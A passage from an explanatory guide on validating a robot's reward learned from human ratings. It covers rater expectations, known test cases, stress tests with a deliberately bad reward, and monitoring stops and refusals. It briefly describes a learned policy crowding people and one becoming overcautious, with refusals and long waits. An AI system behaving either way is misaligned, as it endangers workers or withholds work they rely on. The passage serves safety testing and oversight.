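Before each batch of ratings, the company can ask raters what they expect of the robot. Few people can estimate a stopping time in seconds, so it is probably better to show raters a paused video of the moving robot and have them mark where it would come to rest after a stop command. The company can then compare their marks with the measured stopping point.

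If most raters expect the robot to stop much sooner than it does, their ratings of close passes are suspect. Their ratings of other things, such as whether the robot put a cup the right way up, may still be good. The company should store the raters' answers about what they expect the robot to do, along with the date, the ratings, the version of the policy and what the raters had been told. Asking only at the start of a session isn't enough, because beliefs can change during it.

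#### Test the learned reward on known cases

Engineers should write down, before training, some choices where the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's taste. For the robot that needs 0.6 seconds to stop, these could be:

| Choice | The reward should favour | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a standing worker at 0.5 m or at 1.5 m, both equally fast | 1.5 m | Raters like close passes for their own sake, or the learner thinks so |
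| The same choice, but the wide pass takes two seconds longer | 1.5 m | The penalty for a collision is too low |
| Pass a worker at 1.5 m or wait until they leave | Pass | Raters underestimated the robot |
| Take a short or a long route through an empty room | Short | The learner has mistaken caution for a liking for detours |

The second case would expose the learner that inferred $c = 0$, but the first would not if the missing penalty was the only error in its reward, because the learner would rank two equally fast passes as equally good. Engineers should include choices where the safer option is worse in some other way, such as speed. They should also calculate the collision penalty implied by the reward and check whether anyone would defend it.

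Passing these tests doesn't prove that the reward is right. Skalse and Abate's worst-case results show that a reward function can agree with the true one in many situations and still be badly wrong elsewhere. The tests should therefore cover every kind of place where the robot will work and every kind of load it will handle, and engineers should rerun them after each round of ratings.

#### Try to break the limits

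The separation monitor, force limits and protective stops should run on hardware that the learning program can't write to. To test whether this protection depends on a good reward, the company can train a copy of the policy on a deliberately bad one that gives points for approaching people. With nobody nearby, engineers then run the copy on the real robot and move a dummy towards the robot. The robot should stop in time. If it hits the dummy, some of the safety depended on the learned behaviour.

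One successful test is not enough, because a policy that makes 300 varied passes without a violation could still have a true violation rate as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that violations occur less than once in 1,000 passes, the company would need about 3,000 passes without one. It can run many of these in simulation, provided the simulated robot brakes like the real one.

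#### Count stops and refusals

Once the robot is in use, a rise in protective stops after a round of ratings may mean that it has learned to crowd people, or just that the week was busy. Bajrami and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by replaying the same recorded movements of people against each possible safety setting. A company could replay recorded movements against the old and new versions of a policy and count how many stops each would have caused.

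Refusals, long waits and manual interventions deserve as much attention as protective stops, because a robot that has become too cautious rarely triggers a protective stop. If workers keep switching the robot off or doing its job themselves, the company should ask them what they thought it was about to do.
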